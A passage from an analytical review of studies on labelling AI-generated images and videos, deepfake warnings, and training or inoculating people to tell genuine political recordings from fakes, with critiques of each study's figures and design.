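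Platforms often fail to label AI-generated material. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which only 61 percent of test uploads with standard AI markers received a label. Only 33 percent of the deepfakes that experts identified in the areas the auditors sampled had one. These figures concern labels on AI material, but a ministry's signature on a genuine recording also has to remain intact through the same uploading process.

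### What the wording of an AI label changes

Most experiments on labels test only whether they reduce belief in fakes. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans, who each saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. Some posts had no label. After an unrelated distractor task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

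Every label lowered belief, but the wording affected how much. In the first experiment, a label that called the image AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (SD), compared with 0.27 SD for one that called it manipulated and 0.23 SD for one that called it false. The most effective label in the second experiment told viewers both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people. It lowered belief by 0.34 SD, which puts the average belief of people who saw it at about the 37th percentile of those who saw no label. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

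A platform can attach the "AI-generated" label automatically whenever it finds a marker in the file. A label warning that an image could mislead people is more effective but harder to apply widely, because someone has to judge the claim, which takes time and invites accusations of bias.

All of the images were both artificial and misleading, so the experiments didn't test the label's effect on genuine material or on true statements with AI-made illustrations. Research on text gives some reason for concern. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of British adults thought an article was less accurate if it had an AI label. Earlier studies of labelled text had mixed results.

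### Whether unlabelled posts seem more genuine

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested how labelling AI-generated images affects belief in true and false claims. They showed 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union 24 posts that had circulated online or used pictures that had. Each post paired a true or false claim with a photograph or an AI-generated image, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. Participants judged whether each claim was true.

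People correctly rejected 84.9 percent of false claims illustrated with AI images when the images were labeled, and 82.1 percent when they were not. But the labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. They did not raise belief in true claims illustrated with real photographs.

Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their discernment score (d′) was 0.41, compared with 0.47 for those who saw no labels, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether the claim was true, instead of thinking harder about it.

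Labelling some items can therefore make unlabelled ones seem more genuine, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. In this experiment, however, the posts that benefited were cheapfakes, real photographs with false captions, which AI labels do not mark. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. It may not always occur, though. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no similar effect when they tested AI labels on written headlines.

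The drop in belief in true claims matters for governments that use AI openly. European law may require a ministry to label a true announcement delivered by an avatar of its minister. If viewers respond as they did in this experiment, the label will lead some of them to doubt the announcement.

Participants relied on the labels even when a third of them were wrong, so an "AI-Generated" label applied by mistake or through an attacker's trick could also discredit a genuine video. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite Hameleers and Marquart's finding that maliciously assigned misinformation labels can reduce the credibility of authentic content.

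People also doubt correct labels. Among participants who saw only accurate labels, 48.9 percent thought some real photographs had been wrongly labelled as AI, though being asked about it may have prompted that belief. Even so, 75.7 percent of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

### Crediting AI use in detail

Explaining how someone used AI might keep viewers from treating a label as a verdict. LeeYouk tested this with a feed in which creators record the technique they used, its purpose, the source image and the parts they altered. Fifteen viewers examined nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, three with fully AI-generated images, three with partly AI-edited images and three with original images.

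Viewers often approved of the disclosure but still distrusted the image. For an AI image of world leaders, they rated their comfort with the disclosure at 3.53 out of 5 on average and their trust in the image's authenticity at 1.73. Their distrust was sensible, since the scene was fabricated. They later rated the credibility of an original image at 4.27, a partly edited one at 2.33 and a fully generated one at 1.53.

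The results for genuine images look encouraging, but nobody in the study saw the posts without credits, and the images differed in content. Viewers might have found the original photographs just as credible without the credits. The averages are also rough because the study had only 15 viewers.

The creators' side of the study raises doubts about the accuracy of the credits. When 15 creators filled in the form, nine attached a source image for a picture that had come without one, and one listed audio clean-up for three silent images. The feed also showed "No AI involvement detected" when neither the creator nor the detection software reported any AI, but in LeeYouk's own test the software missed 65 of 100 partly AI-edited images. Viewers who took that message as proof that no AI was used would trust many edited pictures more than they should.

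### Labelling genuine speeches as genuine

Nearly all of this evidence comes from still pictures, but *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used video of an official speaking. Its 204 participants, many of them students, watched 51 short clips of Joe Biden, 27 of them deepfakes. Text below every clip, including the genuine ones, identified it as an "actual video" or a "Deepfake". Later in the same session, participants read the statements and tried to remember how each had been labelled.

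Participants remembered the label correctly for 93.8 percent of the deepfakes and 84.2 percent of the genuine clips. They misremembered genuine clips as deepfakes more often than the reverse, and the difference was statistically significant. At these error rates, people who saw 2,000 labelled clips, 100 of them fake, would remember about six fakes as genuine and about 300 genuine clips as fake.

The 15.8 percent of genuine clips that participants remembered as fake is close to the 14 or 15 percent that viewers of unlabelled Biden and Trump speeches called fake. The first task tested memory and the second immediate judgement, but the comparison gives no sign that an "actual video" label removes much doubt. Tenhundfeld and colleagues had no group that watched without labels, so their experiment can't show how much the labels helped.

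Participants may also have worked out many answers from the words alone. In one fake, Biden said nobody should own any gun except a musket. People who found the fake statements more believable were worse at telling the two kinds of clip apart, so labels on plausible fakes would probably be harder to remember. The fakes were also technically crude, made by animating a still photograph and adding a voice from a phone app.

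According to the study's title, people who dislike Biden remembered the labels better. One statistical model supports this for the deepfakes, but a direct comparison of groups with different opinions of him found no clear difference in their ability to tell fake from genuine. It is safer to conclude that people of all political views mostly remembered the labels, and that those who forgot tended to think recordings were fake.

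### Warnings that do not identify the fake

A platform that knows fakes are circulating but can't identify them might warn its users in general terms. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this on about 1,100 British adults in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*. Some participants saw a well-made fake clip of the actor Tom Cruise among four genuine clips of him, while the others saw five genuine clips.

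Without a warning, 32.9 percent of those who saw the deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1 percent of those who saw only genuine clips. Another group learned beforehand that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Just 21.6 percent of this group picked only the deepfake, and nearly half picked more than one clip and so rejected at least one genuine recording.

The warned group had some ability to find the fake. Just over half of them chose exactly one clip, and about two in five of those chose correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing. But most of the warned group still got at least one video wrong. The unwarned groups answered a different question, so the experiment can't show how much the warning changed belief in the genuine clips. The experiment with Mitt Romney's 2002 debate did measure this, and found that a general warning made people doubt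 a genuine recording.

Lewis and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why such warnings are weak. If viewers can't tell fakes from genuine clips, a clip they call fake is no more likely to be fake than any other. They then need someone they trust to tell them which clip is fake. An official the public already distrusts can't do this, as the response to Netanyahu's videos showed.

Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that deepfakes still influenced viewers who had been warned that the video was fake. Similarly, damage to Nancy Pelosi's reputation remained after a fact-check.

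### Training people to tell the difference

Training aims to help people tell real media from fake without relying on a label. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short methods with no training. They recruited 1,200 Americans, of whom 1,112 gave usable answers, and tested each person on ten AI-generated images and five real photographs. They then preregistered their hypotheses and repeated the study with 561 new participants.

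| Training | Fakes recognised, main study | Real images recognised, main study | Fakes recognised, repeat | Real images recognised, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 83.3% |
| Written tips on common errors | 68.8% | 83.0% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| Same tips with example pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| Game of finding the error | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% | 74.8% |
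| Ten rounds of practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 69.2% | 85.0% |
| Explanation of how AI makes images | 64.5% | 84.0% | 71.8% | 80.2% |

Tips with example pictures worked best, raising the share of fakes people recognised by 13 percentage points in both studies. Written tips also helped in both. The game had a clear benefit only in the repeat study, where it also made people worse at recognising real photographs.

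Geissler and colleagues say that training improved detection without reducing trust in real images, but their data leave the effect on trust uncertain. They tested whether accuracy on real photographs changed by less than five points in either direction, and the main study was too small to settle this for any method. For the tips with example pictures, the result was compatible with anything from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine.

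Even so, this training was much better than a bare warning. Discernment (d′), calculated from the group averages, rose from 1.28 to 1.49 in the main study and from 1.45 to 1.84 in the repeat. People also became more inclined to answer "fake", which explains some of the extra fakes they caught. If 100 of 2,000 images were fake, then at the main study's rates, trained people would catch 13 more fakes but raise 76 more false alarms, or about six for each extra fake caught. At the repeat's rates, they would catch 13 more fakes and raise only about four more false alarms. The warning above the genuine Romney clip and the deepfake in the companion experiment would lead to about 18 false alarms for each extra fake caught.

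Two weeks later, no trained group in the main study was still clearly better at recognising fakes than the untrained group. In the repeat, only the group that had seen example pictures kept a clear advantage, recognising 77.5 percent of fakes compared with 68.9 percent. Because this advantage lasted in only one of the two studies, it is weak evidence that the training has a lasting effect.

### Why feedback should help, and why it has not yet

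Practice with feedback should help people tell genuine pictures from fakes without making them more suspicious overall. Feedback shows them when they have wrongly rejected a genuine picture as well as when a fake has fooled them, so they can learn which signs to use and stop relying on misleading ones. A warning alone tells viewers to expect more fakes but doesn't teach them how to recognise one, so they tend to call more of everything fake.

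The experiment supports only half of this reasoning. Ten rounds of practice, with five real and five fake images, did not make people more suspicious of real photographs, but did not help them find fakes either. Ten examples may be too few. Geissler and colleagues cite a study in which practice on 128 images of faces improved people's accuracy but left it close to chance. Longer or repeated practice might work better, but this is unproven.

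The examples used in training probably matter too. Geissler and colleagues describe research by Chen and colleagues in which repeated training on the flaws of AI-made faces led people to call more faces synthetic. Chen and colleagues suspected that a lack of real faces in the training was the cause. The tips with example pictures also showed only fakes, so a sensible next test would be to add genuine pictures with blur, odd shadows and compression damage.

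Tips about visible flaws can also go out of date. One tip in the experiment was to look for missing, extra or merged fingers. Current generators rarely make that mistake, and someone who learned the tip in 2023 might have been more likely to believe that Netanyahu's genuine press conference was fake. The experiment used still images, and nobody knows whether its lessons transfer to a recording of a familiar politician, where the voice is often the most useful clue.

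### Preparing people for political fakes

Inoculation training warns people about manipulation before they encounter it, usually by showing them a weakened example. In *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, Zhang, Kim and Scott compared a written version and an interactive game with no training. Participants then saw a political deepfake that either matched or contradicted their opinions. Those who had received either form of training found the deepfake less credible, were more aware of deepfakes, and were more willing to look for information and debunk them.

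The fakes imitated Joe Biden and Donald Trump, which makes the experiment more relevant to officials than the tests with pictures. In *'Inoculation' helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds*, Zhang describes the result as an improved ability to spot such fakes. But the reported results cover only fakes, and people who had merely become more suspicious would also rate a fake as less credible. The experiment can't separate the two explanations without genuine speeches by the same men. Participants also agreed more with the false claim when the deepfake contradicted their opinions, so finding a deepfake less credible did not fully protect them from its claim.

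Nobody knows how long the effect of deepfake training lasts, but research on ordinary misinformation suggests that reminders can extend it. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments with 11,759 Americans. They tested written, game and video versions of the training over time, and a later booster helped. A booster for deepfakes would also repeat the message that recordings can be fake, so researchers who test one should show people genuine speeches after the initial training and after each booster, to see whether people get better at spotting fakes or only become more suspicious.
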